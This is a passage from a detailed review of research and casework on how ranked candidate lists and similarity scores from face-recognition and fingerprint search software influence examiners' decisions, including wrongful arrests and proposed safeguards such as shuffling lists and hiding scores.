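The examiners did better because they picked fewer wrong faces. On mate-absent lists, they correctly rejected everyone about 25 percentage points more often than the untrained group. When the mate was present, they picked the wrong person about 20 points less often, but they were as likely as the others to say that nobody matched. Only seven examiners took part, so their average is uncertain by roughly 15 points either way. It may understate their ability, because 18 seconds allows about two seconds per face,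 and earlier research found that examiners gain most from longer viewing.

Training may not fully explain the examiners' advantage. On the same test, *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports 76% for seven super-recognizers, people with an exceptional natural ability with faces. That is not reliably different from the examiners' 69%. White and colleagues could not tell whether the passport office's examiners had learned the skill or had ended up in the job because they already had it.

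Mates are much rarer in real passport checks than in this test. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one application in 400 is fraudulent. At 60 lists a day, an officer would see a mate about once every seven working days, and would have good reason to expect none in the next list. White and colleagues suspect that officers detect an even smaller share of mates in real checks than in the test.

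Rank alone would not solve this problem. Even if the software always put the mate first when there was one, a reviewer who always chose rank 1 would be wrong on every mate-absent list, and so would still score 50% in White and colleagues' test.

Other information in the ranking may help too. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes a method for databases that hold several photographs of the same person. If the rank-1 candidate is the person in the probe image, that person's other photographs should also rank high. A model trained on the ranks of those other photographs can estimate whether the person in the probe image is in the database. A reviewer who sees a shuffled list with one photograph per person doesn't have this information.

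### Better software and closer lookalikes

Algorithms have improved greatly since White and colleagues' test. The software they used put the mate among the top eight candidates in about 90% of searches in a benchmark with 1.6 million police photographs. With good photographs, the leading algorithms of 2023 rarely miss the mate, according to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology*.

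Better software misses fewer mates, but it also returns more convincing non-mates. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Clothier and colleagues compared candidate lists from older and newer algorithms. Examiners did worse with the newer algorithms' lists, choosing the mate less often when it was present and rejecting every candidate less often when it was absent.

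Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how often people mistake lookalikes for the same person. They scored about nine million pairs of photographs of different people with four current commercial algorithms. For each algorithm, they set thresholds that one such pair in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million would pass, then took the three highest-scoring pairs between each threshold and the next. The 801 volunteers received no training and saw no scores. Each judged 12 pairs, nine of which showed different people. They accepted 8.5% of the different-person pairs in the lowest score band as the same person, and 21% in the highest.

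Edakoth and colleagues say that the volunteers applied a less conservative criterion to the highest band, because $c$ fell from 0.46 to 0.18. But the volunteers saw the bands mixed together in random order and couldn't have known which band a pair belonged to. Each value of $c$ also used the same 67% hit rate from the same mated pairs, so any rise in false acceptances lowers $c$ automatically. A simpler explanation is that the high-scoring lookalikes look more alike than the lower-scoring ones.

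Real searches would produce harder cases. A database of several million strangers should contain a few who score above the one-in-a-million threshold, and all of them would score higher than any non-mate in this study. Edakoth and colleagues used single pairs but expect the same decline with candidate lists.

Their participants accepted high-scoring non-mates more often even when they could not see the scores, so records from working systems of reviewers choosing high-scoring candidates would not show that the scores influenced them. The same problem made it hard to interpret the false identifications near the top of the list in the first covert fingerprint test.

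Argueta and colleagues found a similar effect in an experiment that tested witnesses instead of reviewers. The 104 students learned a face from photographs and then looked for it among six people, shown one at a time in random order. In lineups without the right person, one photograph was the software's rank-1 non-mate from a search of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 images, and the other five were fillers who looked less like the target. Students picked the rank-1 non-mate in 8%, 9% and 20% of these lineups, respectively. With the largest database, they picked each filler about 8% of the time on average. The students did not know which photograph the software had ranked first, so their choices could reflect only the face itself, not knowledge of its rank.

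The 20% figure comes from only six target faces, and the largest set of images came from a later release of the photograph collection than the other two sets. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but Edakoth and colleagues also found an increase.

### Ten faces or a hundred

Investigators sometimes get much longer lists than the eight faces in White and colleagues' test. *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, written evidence that White, Towler and colleagues gave to the UK Parliament in 2021, explains that poor images make the mate less likely to rank first, so operators may review over 100 candidates to avoid missing it.

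Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested how the length of a candidate list affects reviewers, first with inexperienced people and then with experienced facial reviewers. Argueta and colleagues report that the lists had 10, 50 or 100 candidates for a group of Australian government employees who examined faces for a living. Lists of 100 led to more false alarms, fewer correct matches, lower confidence and slower answers. Experience did not remove any of these effects.

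Longer lists inevitably cause some increase in false alarms, because each extra non-mate is another chance to make a mistake. If a reviewer wrongly accepted any given non-mate 0.5% of the time, the chance of at least one such error would be about 5% with 10 non-mates, 22% with 50 and 39% with 100. The 0.5% rate is invented, and the calculation exaggerates the growth because candidates further down the list look less like the probe and are easier to reject. A longer list can also reduce correct matches, because a reviewer who settles on a lookalike may never choose the mate.

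The fingerprint examiners in the covert tests missed mates about equally often on lists of 10 and 20 candidates. This does not contradict the findings of Heyer and colleagues, who compared lists that differed much more in length. The fingerprint examiners also had to record a decision on every candidate, whereas a reviewer scanning a gallery can pass over a face without really judging it.

Findings on response time also appear to conflict. Dror and Wertheim found more missed mates in quick comparisons, but Heyer and colleagues' reviewers were more accurate when they answered quickly. Heyer and colleagues explain that reviewers who recognised the mate did so early, while those who failed to find it kept searching and eventually guessed, so a long response time was a sign of a hard list. The researchers did not set how long people looked in either study, so neither shows whether telling reviewers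 to slow down would improve their decisions.

The best list length for a laboratory depends on the quality of its photographs. With good portraits, modern software nearly always ranks the mate first, and another 90 candidates mostly add opportunities for error. With a dim still from a shop camera, a list of 10 may leave out the mate, so the reviewer cannot find it. Heyer and colleagues measured how much a long list hinders reviewers, which a laboratory has to weigh against the mates that a short list would miss.

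### Random scores beside three innocent faces

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, by the psychologists Stewart and Kukucka, reports the experiment closest to the question of displayed scores. They recruited 156 adults online, paid them $2.65 each and asked them to identify criminals from face searches. They presented the study as a comparison of two face recognition programs and later excluded seven people who had guessed its real purpose, leaving 149.

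In one task, each volunteer saw a surveillance image of a white man wanted for armed robbery, with three candidates on the same page. Stewart and Kukucka found the candidates through reverse image searches and presumed that all three were innocent. For each volunteer, they randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84, and explained that a higher score meant the algorithm had rated the face as more similar. Volunteers rated each face's similarity to the wanted man from 1 to 7, then picked one as the culprit or answered "none of them".

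In the other task, the candidates were black men and had no scores. Each came with a random piece of biography instead: convictions for similar crimes, imprisonment at the time of this crime, or past military service. The results of the two tasks differ in an unexpected way:

| Task | Information shown | Mean similarity rating | Share of those who picked someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
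| Scores | 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Scores | 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Biography | Similar crimes in the past | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| Biography | In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Biography | Served in the military | 3.14 | 22.6% |

Volunteers rated the face with a score of 98 as more similar than the face with 84, by about one point on a seven-point scale (p < .001 for the overall effect). But the scores did not change whom they picked. Of the 110 people who chose a culprit, 38 chose the face with 98, 35 the face with 90 and 37 the face with 84, an almost even split (p = .938). The criminal record changed the similarity ratings only slightly (p = .058 overall), but the face shown with it received half of the choices.

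In their abstract, Stewart and Kukucka accurately report that high scores raised the similarity ratings and that volunteers most often misidentified the candidates with guilt-suggestive biographies. They don't mention that they had also predicted that volunteers would most often misidentify the candidates with high scores, and did not find this. A reader who knows only the abstract would probably miss that. In their discussion, they write that both kinds of bias "impeded simulated attempts" at identification, although for the scores they had evidence only about ratings.

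In the score task, 74% of the volunteers picked an innocent man. This suggests that untrained people readily choose someone from a list of lookalikes, but not that scores make them do it, because the task had no comparison group that didn't see scores.

With 110 choices, a 95% interval for the share that went to the face with a score of 98 runs from about 26% to 43%, against the 33% expected by chance. An effect as large as that of the criminal record is therefore very unlikely, but the experiment would not have detected a shift of several percentage points. A shift of that size would matter to a police force that runs thousands of searches.

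The ratings may also overstate how much the scores changed what people saw. Volunteers read a number described as a measure of similarity and then had to give their own number for similarity, so some may have moved their answer towards the algorithm's without seeing the face any differently. If the score had made one face look much more like the robber, more people should have chosen that face.

### Scores that always followed position

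Stewart and Kukucka randomised the order of the faces but not the order of the scores. They report that the first candidate always had a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84. The highest-scoring face was therefore always first on the page, so it is unclear whether volunteers rated it higher because of its score or its position. Using all six possible orders of the three scores would have separated these effects.

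This flaw weakens the finding on ratings more than the finding on choices. Ranked lists in real systems also put the highest score first, and in this experiment a high score and first position together did not make volunteers more likely to pick that face. The finding on choices could still be misleading if score and position had opposite effects, for example if the score drew volunteers to the first face but they remembered the last one better.

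Other features of the design limit the null result:

- All three scores were high. On a scale of 0 to 100, 84 still looks like a good match, so volunteers had little reason to dismiss anyone. A list with scores of 98, 52 and 47 might have produced a different result.
- Each volunteer judged one scored list, and everyone saw the same wanted man and the same three candidates. Another set of faces could have given the score more influence, or less.
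- The culprit was never on the list. The experiment therefore can't show whether a score helps people find a mate, or whether a low score leads them to overlook one.

The volunteers may also have paid too little attention to the scores. At the end, they judged six statements about what they had seen, such as whether one candidate had a score of 66. Stewart and Kukucka had planned to exclude anyone who made more than one error, but only 21 of the 149 (14%) would have passed, so they kept everyone. A person guessing at random would pass 11% of the time. The test measured memory as well as attention, and the volunteers must have noticed something, because their ratings changed. Still, if they barely registered the scores, the experiment is poor evidence that scores have no effect on choices.

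Stewart and Kukucka argue that they probably underestimated the bias, because their candidates were only moderately similar to the wanted man, real lists are longer, and they did not exclude inattentive volunteers. This argument is reasonable for the ratings. Closer lookalikes might also have let the scores affect choices, since expectations should matter most when the images are ambiguous. But three-quarters of the volunteers identified one of these faces as the wanted man, so the images were already fairly ambiguous.

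The lack of professionals in the sample matters less for police searches than for forensic examination. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government audit in which only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. In White and colleagues' study, trained examiners picked wrong faces far less often than untrained people, so a misleading score would have fewer uncertain decisions to influence. It is unknown whether it would influence a similar share of those decisions.

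In 2021, before there was good evidence from experiments with lists, White, Towler and colleagues told Parliament that the match scores shown to operators can bias them and lead to confident misidentifications. They cited the booklet experiment by Howard and colleagues, who had shown people a verdict of "same" or "different" beside single pairs of faces, with no score and no list. The warning may be right, but a verdict is a much stronger hint than a score, and Stewart and Kukucka's result is a reason not to treat the two as equivalent.

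### The order of the faces

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied only the order of the faces on a candidate list. White and colleagues shuffled the positions so that order would not affect their results, and did not report whether order had any effect. Heyer and colleagues varied the length of the list. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, position and score always changed together. Argueta and colleagues' 2026 review of how examiners use candidate lists discusses the work by White, Clothier and Heyer but no study of order. Naser and colleagues tested the display of percentages, not order.

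A 2012 conference talk by Heyer, Semmler and McLindin, listed among the University of Adelaide's publications, asked whether decision aids help or hinder people searching for one face among many. The closest published test of list position alone is the first covert fingerprint experiment. Dror and colleagues reported that the mate's position affected examiners' false exclusions and false inconclusives, but that the effect depended on how long examiners looked. The overall share of missed mates did not differ detectably between positions.

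Testing the effect of rank with faces would take fairly little work. Researchers could show reviewers the same close non-match at rank 1 on some lists and rank 8 on others, telling them that software had ranked the candidates but not showing scores. If reviewers picked the non-match on 40% of lists when it came first and 30% when it came last, about 350 lists in each condition would usually be enough to detect the difference, assuming the decisions are independent. The 24 passport officers in White and colleagues' second experiment judged 4,320 lists in total, in sessions of about forty minutes each.

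## What laboratory records, test programmes and wrongful arrests show

In casework, the agency or its software vendor, rather than a researcher, decides what examiners see. Casework records cover far more searches than any experiment. But agencies rarely know for certain who left a print or appears in a video, so the records show what examiners concluded more often than whether they were right.

### What agencies show their examiners

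Some software displays a verdict as well as a score. The Maine State Police use Case AFIS, an IDEMIA program that compares a case's unknown prints with the known prints submitted in that case, not with a statewide database. According to the State of Maine's *Entering and Searching Prints in Case AFIS* (2024), the program marks results scoring above 3,500 as "IDENT" and lower ones as "NON-IDENT". The latent print section calls 3,500 "a relatively arbitrary threshold" and requires examiners to check every result themselves.

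Practitioners insist that examiners, not AFIS, make "idents", yet this program also uses that word. The button Maine's examiners use to record their decision already shows the software's answer as a green tick or a red cross. Similar coloured labels influenced the students in Fysh and Bindemann's study, and the effect was largest when a pair of lookalikes was wrongly labelled "same".

Maine's examiners are trained, though, and a single case usually involves few known people, so close non-matches should be much rarer than in a database search. The red cross may be the bigger risk, because a smudged print can score below 3,500 against its true source, and an examiner who sees "NON-IDENT" beside it may look less carefully. Nobody appears to have tested either effect with this program.

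The FBI Laboratory uses the software's ranking to save work. Its examiners now compare fewer candidates per search because the algorithm has improved, according to *Next Generation Identification system*. In the laboratory's validation tests, the first candidate was the mate in 99.3% of trials when its score was at least 1,200 points above the second's. That figure would be lower in casework if a smaller share of the prints had a mate in the database.

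Face recognition systems often return more candidates than anyone will compare closely. Jennifer Coulson, an image examiner for the Michigan State Police, described her agency's system in the American Civil Liberties Union's *Deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), from a lawsuit in which the ACLU represented a man whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested. Each of the system's two main algorithms returns either 243 candidates or none, ranked by similarity, with the score directly below each photograph. A further search of an FBI database returns 50 candidates or none.

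Coulson typically compares about the first 25 faces in detail if the probe image is clear, and up to about 150 if it is poor. Rank therefore determines which candidates she examines, whether or not it affects how she judges them. She testified that she can see the scores but doesn't look at them. That may be true, but the students whom Fysh and Bindemann told to ignore the labels still did worse when a label was wrong.

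Michigan's examiners write up only the comparisons that produce a lead. If Coulson rejects 40 faces and then finds a promising one, the case file doesn't show how many she rejected or why. Even a researcher with full access to the files could not work out how rank had affected her decisions.

### Houston's casework in 2018

The most detailed published casework data come from the Houston Forensic Science Center. Gardner, Kelley and Neuman (2021), in *Latent print comparison and examiner conclusions*, analysed a year of its fingerprint work. *Latent Print Comparison and Examiner Conclusions* (2020), a summary by CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, gives the total as 20,494 prints and 17 examiners, all certified and with at least five years' experience. The laboratory can report a promising AFIS candidate to police as a "preliminary AFIS association", which is a lead rather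 than a full identification.

The examiners judged about 45% of the prints good enough to search, and roughly a fifth of the searches led to an association. Searches of the county and federal databases were nearly five times as likely to lead to an association as searches of the state database. One examiner reported an association for 13.3% of AFIS results and another for 27.1%.

Chance is unlikely to explain that gap. CSAFE counts 11,812 entries into AFIS, probably including repeat searches of the same print. If the 17 examiners had shared these equally and worked to the same standard, their rates would have ranged from about 18% to 23%. Prints from the same case tend to succeed or fail together, which would widen the range somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

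Examiners also differed in which prints they thought worth searching, so the gap still doesn't show that some accept weaker matches than others. Suppose two examiners each receive 1,000 prints, of which 100 have a source that AFIS will find. One searches only the 369 clearest prints and the other searches 752. If both recognise every true source, they identify the same 100 people, but their rates are 27.1% and 13.3%. The second examiner looks more cautious only because they searched more poor prints.

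Gardner and colleagues compared outcomes by type of case, source of the print, database and examiner. Their results do not show whether any examiner relied more than others on the top of the list. If part of the gap comes from borderline comparisons, rank would be most likely to influence those decisions.

### Why hits at rank 1 cannot show bias

As of October 2026, no laboratory appears to have published the ranks at which its examiners found their real hits. Such data would be useful for setting the length of a list, but they would say little about bias. The invented laboratory used earlier to show how much weight rank deserves can illustrate this. Among its 1,000 searches, the mate was at rank 1 in 240 and lower on the list in 30. That left 760 lists, including those 30, with a non-mate at rank 1. Four examiners working through these lists would leave the following records:

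| Examiner | Hits at rank 1 | Hits lower down | Share of hits at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises 80% of mates at every rank | 192 | 24 | 89% |
| Recognises 80% at rank 1 but only 40% lower down | 192 | 12 | 94% |
| Recognises 80% at every rank and wrongly identifies 1% of rank-1 non-mates | 200 | 24 | 89% |
| Recognises 80% at rank 1 and never looks further | 192 | 0 | 100% |

The first examiner ignores rank entirely, yet 89% of the hits are at rank 1 because the software usually puts the mates there. The second misses 18 of the 30 lower-ranked mates, three times as many as the first, but this raises the share of hits at rank 1 by only five points, which a slightly better algorithm could also do. The third makes about eight false identifications, but they don't visibly change the record because each one looks like another hit. Even the fourth examiner's 100% could come from a careful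 person using excellent software.

The record can't separate these people because a list of hits doesn't include missed mates. Someone would have to re-examine the candidates that examiners rejected, or add prints with known sources to the caseload, as Dror and Wertheim did.

### Error rates on pairs from database searches

Tests with known answers can measure errors directly. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports the FBI and Noblis study behind the 7.5% false-negative rate that Gibb and Riemen cite. The researchers gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs each and took the non-mated pairs from difficult comparisons produced by searches of the FBI's database. Examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons with non-mates (0.1%), and no two of them made the same one. For five of the six pairs, most examiners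 correctly made an exclusion, so unusual resemblance can't fully explain the errors.

By 2021 the FBI's database had grown from 58 million people to about 128 million, and its newer software was better at finding lookalikes. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues tested whether these changes had made examiners less accurate. Their 156 examiners falsely identified 0.2% of the non-mated pairs, making between 17 and 28 errors. One examiner made most of them. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the rate of false identifications had risen since 2011.

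Neither test seems to have shown examiners a rank or a score. Ulery and colleagues describe software that presented the two images and recorded the decision. The draft instructions for the later test, *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 Study*, list what examiners would learn about each pair: which finger the known print came from, the surface that held the latent print and the method used to develop it. Examiners in that test also didn't know that 80 of their 100 pairs were non-mated (To and Cuellar, 2026, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*).

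However, the call for participants, FBI Laboratory and Noblis' *Latent Print Examiner Black Box Study 2022* (2023), warned examiners that high-ranking non-mates from the newer system might look much more similar to the latent print. Examiners who read this may have been more careful than usual.

Tests on deliberately chosen lookalike prints give much higher error rates. Koehler and Liu (2020), in *Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)*, studied a compulsory test of 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies that included two such pairs. Each pair agreed at eight minutiae but disagreed at another. Many examiners who made false identifications had noted no important difference, and fewer had noticed one but dismissed it as an artefact. In keeping with Chinese practice, the instructions discouraged "inconclusive" answers, which probably led some doubtful examiners to make an identification.

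One of the two pairs had appeared in earlier studies, which Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues (2022), in *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training*, review. They also cite a 2012 study of 158 experts that included lookalikes from a search of about 600 million fingerprint images. The results vary enormously:

| Test | Non-mated pairs | False identifications |
|---|---|---|
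| Ulery and colleagues | Difficult pairs from FBI searches | 6 of 4,083 (0.1%) |
| Hicklin and colleagues | Pairs from searches of the larger FBI database | 0.2% |
| 2012 study | Lookalikes from a very large AFIS search | 2.2% |
| 2013 study | One close non-match | 11 of 124 (8.9%) |
| Later study of experienced examiners | The same pair | 3 of 29 (10.3%) |
| Koehler and Liu | The same pair | 17 of 107 (15.9%) |
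| Koehler and Liu | A second close non-match | 27 of 96 (28.1%) |

The rates at the bottom of the table are for individual pairs that researchers chose because they were hard. No one knows how often examiners see such pairs in casework. If one in 1,000 of Houston's 11,812 AFIS entries returned a lookalike as difficult as Koehler and Liu's, and examiners accepted 21.7% of them, the laboratory would make two or three such errors a year before verification. The one-in-1,000 figure is a guess, and the true number could be much higher or lower.

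These tests measure how often resemblance alone misleads examiners. They can't show that rank is harmless, because no group saw it.

A comparison with the covert experiments gives slightly more reason to suspect that working through a list leads to more errors than judging single pairs. Examiners in Hicklin and colleagues' test falsely excluded 4.2% of mates, while those in Dror and Wertheim's first experiment excluded 14.9%. But Dror and Wertheim chose poor prints, and each of their examiners made 2,400 comparisons, compared with 100 in Hicklin and colleagues' test. Hicklin and colleagues' examiners could also set a print aside as having no value, and did so for 15.8% of mated pairs.

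Researchers could test the effect of rank by showing it to half of the examiners in a study like Hicklin and colleagues', but errors on ordinary search results are too rare for this to work well. Even if seeing "rank 1" doubled the rate of false identifications from 0.2% to 0.4%, a study of that size would detect the difference only about half the time. Close non-matches would work better because false identifications are more common on them. With about 300 judgments in each group, researchers would usually detect a rise in the false identification rate from 22% to 32%.

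Eldridge and colleagues collected about 5,500 marks from 100 donors and had police laboratories search for lookalikes in their own databases. For every search, the laboratory kept the rank-1 candidate and one other. If the examiner didn't think the rank-1 candidate was a good lookalike, the second print was whichever candidate on the list looked closest. The print the software ranks first isn't always the one an examiner finds most similar, so researchers could use these pairs to separate the influence of rank from that of visible resemblance.

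### Wrongful arrests after face searches

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a search with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Nine is a minimum because a wrongful arrest is counted only if somebody discovers both the mistake and the search behind it. New York police made 2,878 arrests from face searches in their first five years of using the technology, but nobody knows how many were mistakes, so the error rate is unknown.

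In most of these cases, the arrested person's rank and score do not seem to be public. The best record concerns Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Coulson ran the search in March 2019, and *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023) reconstructs it in detail. King researches face recognition at the Florida Institute of Technology, and Williams's lawyers paid him for the report.

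The database contained about 49 million images. Williams ranked ninth of 243 on the list from one algorithm, made by the company now called ROC, and did not appear on the list of 243 from the other, made by NEC. The FBI search returned no candidates. Williams's score is unclear.

Coulson chose the software's ninth candidate, not its first, so the case is poor evidence that rank 1 misleads examiners. Rank could still have had a weaker influence, because a reviewer may take a face in the top ten more seriously than the same face at rank 200. Coulson could not remember how many candidates she had compared or whether she had continued after reaching Williams.

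Rank was also of little use in this search. King estimates that the thief's face measured about 43 by 44 pixels, with only 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Vendors had told him that false matches become much more likely when that distance is below about 35 pixels. With such an image, the scores of mates and non-mates move closer together. The high rank-1 hit rates in NIST's tests come from much better photographs, and an examiner who had learned to trust the top of the list on good images would have trusted it too much here.

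Testifying almost four years after the comparison, Coulson said she had based her choice on features including the nose, lips, facial hair and the position of the tips of the ears. But according to King, her own record of the comparison rated the probe image "poor" and listed the ears among the features that were obstructed or not visible. She may have misremembered, or she may have seen detail in a blurred image because Williams's photograph suggested it, as the inspector general thought the FBI's examiners had done with Brandon Mayfield's prints. The documents don't show which happened.

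The software's output also contained two reasons for doubt. Williams was absent from NEC's list, which Coulson noticed but did not act on. The photograph at rank 9 came from his expired driving licence, while his current licence photograph was in the same database and appeared on neither list. If Williams had been the man in the video, both photographs might have ranked high.

Neither is strong evidence. King thinks NEC's algorithm, from about 2011, probably couldn't have handled such a poor image. A poor image can also push one of the true person's photographs off the list. Still, an examiner who had paid more attention to the software might have hesitated. Hiding rank and score would not have made these warnings easier to notice.

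The check by a second person was weak. Coulson sent a senior colleague her lead report without the candidate lists or her notes, so the colleague could judge whether Williams resembled the thief but not whether another candidate resembled the thief more. The colleague also knew whom Coulson had chosen. King reports that the approval came four minutes after the request. Nobody in Detroit's intelligence unit then made an independent comparison.

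Michigan's report carried a warning in bold capitals that the result was a lead, not probable cause for arrest, according to PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*. Detroit police put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to an employee of the shop's security contractor, who had seen the thief only on the same video. She picked Williams, and officers arrested him more than five months later.

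In a 2019 affidavit published by NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, a researcher who advises defence lawyers wrote that one police department had investigated and charged a person who appeared at rank 319. The affidavit doesn't establish that the person was innocent, but like the Williams case, it shows that reviewers sometimes pass over many faces that the software scored as more similar. Defence lawyers have a reason to publicise such cases, so these examples don't show how often reviewers choose rank 1.

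Several wrongful arrests also involved a mistake after the search. *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes three cases in Detroit in which someone identified the suspect from a set of photographs. A face search selects people who look like the culprit, so a witness who then picks the suspect may only be confirming the resemblance. Fingerprint searches don't have this problem. Mayfield had no particular reason to look like the man who left the print, so a witness who picked him out would have added real evidence.

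Detroit's 2023 police rules forbid arrests based only on a face search and an eyewitness identification, and forbid searches with low-quality images. Officers now search rarely. BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, reports nine searches in one year, one of which produced a lead. Searching so rarely may protect people like Williams, but it also gives reviewers little practice. In the experiment by Heyer and colleagues, as Fitzgerald presents it, professional reviewers who handled up to ten images a day made errors 24% of the time, against 10% for those who handled more than 50. The less busy reviewers did no better than novices, who made errors 19% of the time.

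## Proposals to shuffle the list and hide the score

Researchers have proposed several ways to protect examiners from misleading ranks and scores. Some change what the examiner sees, or when, and others add a second person or extra faces. Each targets particular errors and has its own cost:

| Proposal | Error it targets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the candidates | False identifications at rank 1 and missed mates lower down, if examiners expect the mate to come first | Examiners can't start with the likeliest candidate |
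| Hide the score | Deference to a high score and neglect of a mate with a low one | Examiners can't tell an exceptional rank-1 candidate from an ordinary one |
| Reveal rank and score after a recorded decision | The same errors | An extra step, and the revised decision may still be biased |
| Shorten the list or set a score threshold | False identifications of lookalikes, and fatigue | Some mates never reach the examiner |
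| Add a reviewer who does not know the first result | One person's mistakes, especially false identifications | Staff time, and more missed mates if everyone must agree |
| Add faces of people known to be innocent | Picking the best of a bad list | More faces to review |

Most of these proposals have little direct evidence behind them. Heyer and colleagues tested how list length affects professional face reviewers, and Naser and colleagues tested how percentages beside faces affect untrained people. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test in which working examiners knew that a list was in random order, or one in which they compared candidates with and without scores. Dror and Wertheim shuffled some fingerprint lists, but their examiners thought the order was real.

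In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka recommend most of these measures. They start from Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded, a general procedure for limiting bias in expert judgment. Experts following it avoid information irrelevant to their decision. If information is relevant but could bias them, they see as little of it as possible, as late as possible, and document it.

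For face searches, the strict version removes biographical details, hides every number the software computes and shuffles the candidates. A milder version hides the numbers only until the user records a decision, which the user can then change as long as the change is also recorded. Stewart and Kukucka concede that this would not necessarily prevent bias, but anyone reading the file could see that a score had changed the user's mind.

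They also draw on research on eyewitness line-ups to recommend that agencies remind users that the culprit may not be on the list, and show the faces one at a time so that users don't simply choose the one most like the probe image. Fingerprint examiners usually work through candidates one by one, but Dror and Wertheim found no research on whether this is better for AFIS lists than showing the candidates together.

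Stewart and Kukucka's own experiment provides stronger support for removing criminal records from the screen than for removing scores, because only the biographical details changed whom the volunteers picked. None of the candidates was the culprit, so the experiment also can't show how many correct identifications a remedy would prevent.

### The Dutch police workflow

Stewart and Kukucka write that some examiners have advocated hiding the score and shuffling the list, and they cite Gibb and Riemen. But Gibb and Riemen wrote only that the Dutch police were considering this, and that it needed more research. The measures the Dutch police actually use are different. They divide each search among several examiners:

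1. An examiner judges the quality of the latent print and sets a search level from 1 to 3. The level depends on how strongly the print's location ties it to the crime. In one example, an attacker flees an apartment through the hallway, so a bloody print on the hallway wall gets more effort than a print on the inside of the apartment door. Only this examiner knows the circumstances of the case.
2. For the first search, an examiner lets the software encode the print and launches the search, but does not review the result.
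3. A second examiner reviews the candidate list, which shows each reference print with a file number and a score, but no names.
4. If this examiner finds no match, they correct or add to the software's features and search again. If that also fails, a third examiner repeats the process. The search level determines how many attempts a print gets, up to three.
5. If there is a match, two more examiners independently compare the latent print with that one candidate. Before seeing the candidate's print, each marks the features of the latent print in green, yellow or red, for high, moderate or low confidence, and locks the result. Any feature that they notice only after seeing the candidate's print goes down in blue.
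6. If the two agree on an identification, the system produces a court report with both opinions and charts of the matching features. If they disagree, three further examiners can compare the prints by hand and then meet, with none of them senior to the others. If they still disagree, the most conservative opinion stands.

The police often skip the three-person review because other fingerprints have already identified the same person, and the report then states that they skipped it. Examiners also don't handle prints from their own region.

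Marking the latent print first protects against the kind of error the inspector general described in the Mayfield case, in which a candidate's print leads examiners to "find" features in the latent. The blue marks also help, because a colleague can see how much of the claimed agreement depends on features noticed late. Neither measure stops rank or score from influencing the examiner who reviews the list.

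Having a second examiner repeat the search should reduce missed mates. If each examiner missed 27% of mates, as in the first covert test, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss about 7%. The real figure would be higher, because a badly smudged print is hard for everyone. A second search would also help when the first examiner was inattentive for reasons unrelated to rank, whereas shuffling would not.

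The two examiners who check a match see one pair of prints instead of a ranked list. They don't know their colleagues' names or conclusions, and Gibb and Riemen describe the checks as completely blind. However, a pair enters the queue for these checks only after someone has found a match, so the examiners can infer that a colleague thought the prints matched. They will also soon learn that most pairs in the queue match. The police could prevent this by mixing in some pairs known not to match.

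Gibb and Riemen describe the workflow well, but they do not report error rates before and after the Dutch police introduced these measures, so their paper is not evidence that the measures reduce errors. Riemen sits on a users' board run by IDEMIA, as disclosed in the paper.

### What shuffling would cost

The obvious objection to shuffling is that examiners would take longer to find the mate. If examiners in the invented laboratory used earlier recognise every mate and stop when they find it, its 1,000 searches, with 20 candidates each, take the following numbers of comparisons:

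| Lists | Ranked order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| 240 with the mate at rank 1 | 240 | 2,520 |
| 30 with the mate lower down | 330 | 315 |
| 730 without a mate | 14,600 | 14,600 |
| Total | 15,170 | 17,435 |

Shuffling adds only 15% to the work because most of the effort goes into lists without a mate, which the examiner has to finish in any order. If the laboratory requires a conclusion on every candidate, shuffling adds no work, since there are 20,000 comparisons either way.

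Shuffling would add more work in a laboratory that found more matches. If 600 of the 1,000 lists held the mate, with the same proportion of mates at rank 1, it would raise the number of comparisons by 54%. Shuffling would also be impractical for long face lists. Michigan's examiner Jennifer Coulson typically compared about the first 25 of 243 faces. If the list were in random order, the first 25 would include the mate only about one time in ten. An agency could keep the 25 highest-scoring faces and shuffle only those, which would hide most of the ranking without adding comparisons.

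A more serious risk is that shuffling could cause examiners to miss more mates. In the first covert test, examiners did 2.4 points better on mates at the top of the list than on those lower down, a gap that chance could easily produce. If the gap is real and exists because examiners trust the ranking, telling them that the order is random might raise their performance on every candidate to the higher rate. But only 30 of the invented laboratory's 270 mates are below rank 1, so it would gain less than one identification per 1,000 searches. If the gap exists because examiners tire or lose interest after the first candidate, the laboratory would instead lose about five, because shuffling moves most of the 240 top-ranked mates down the list.

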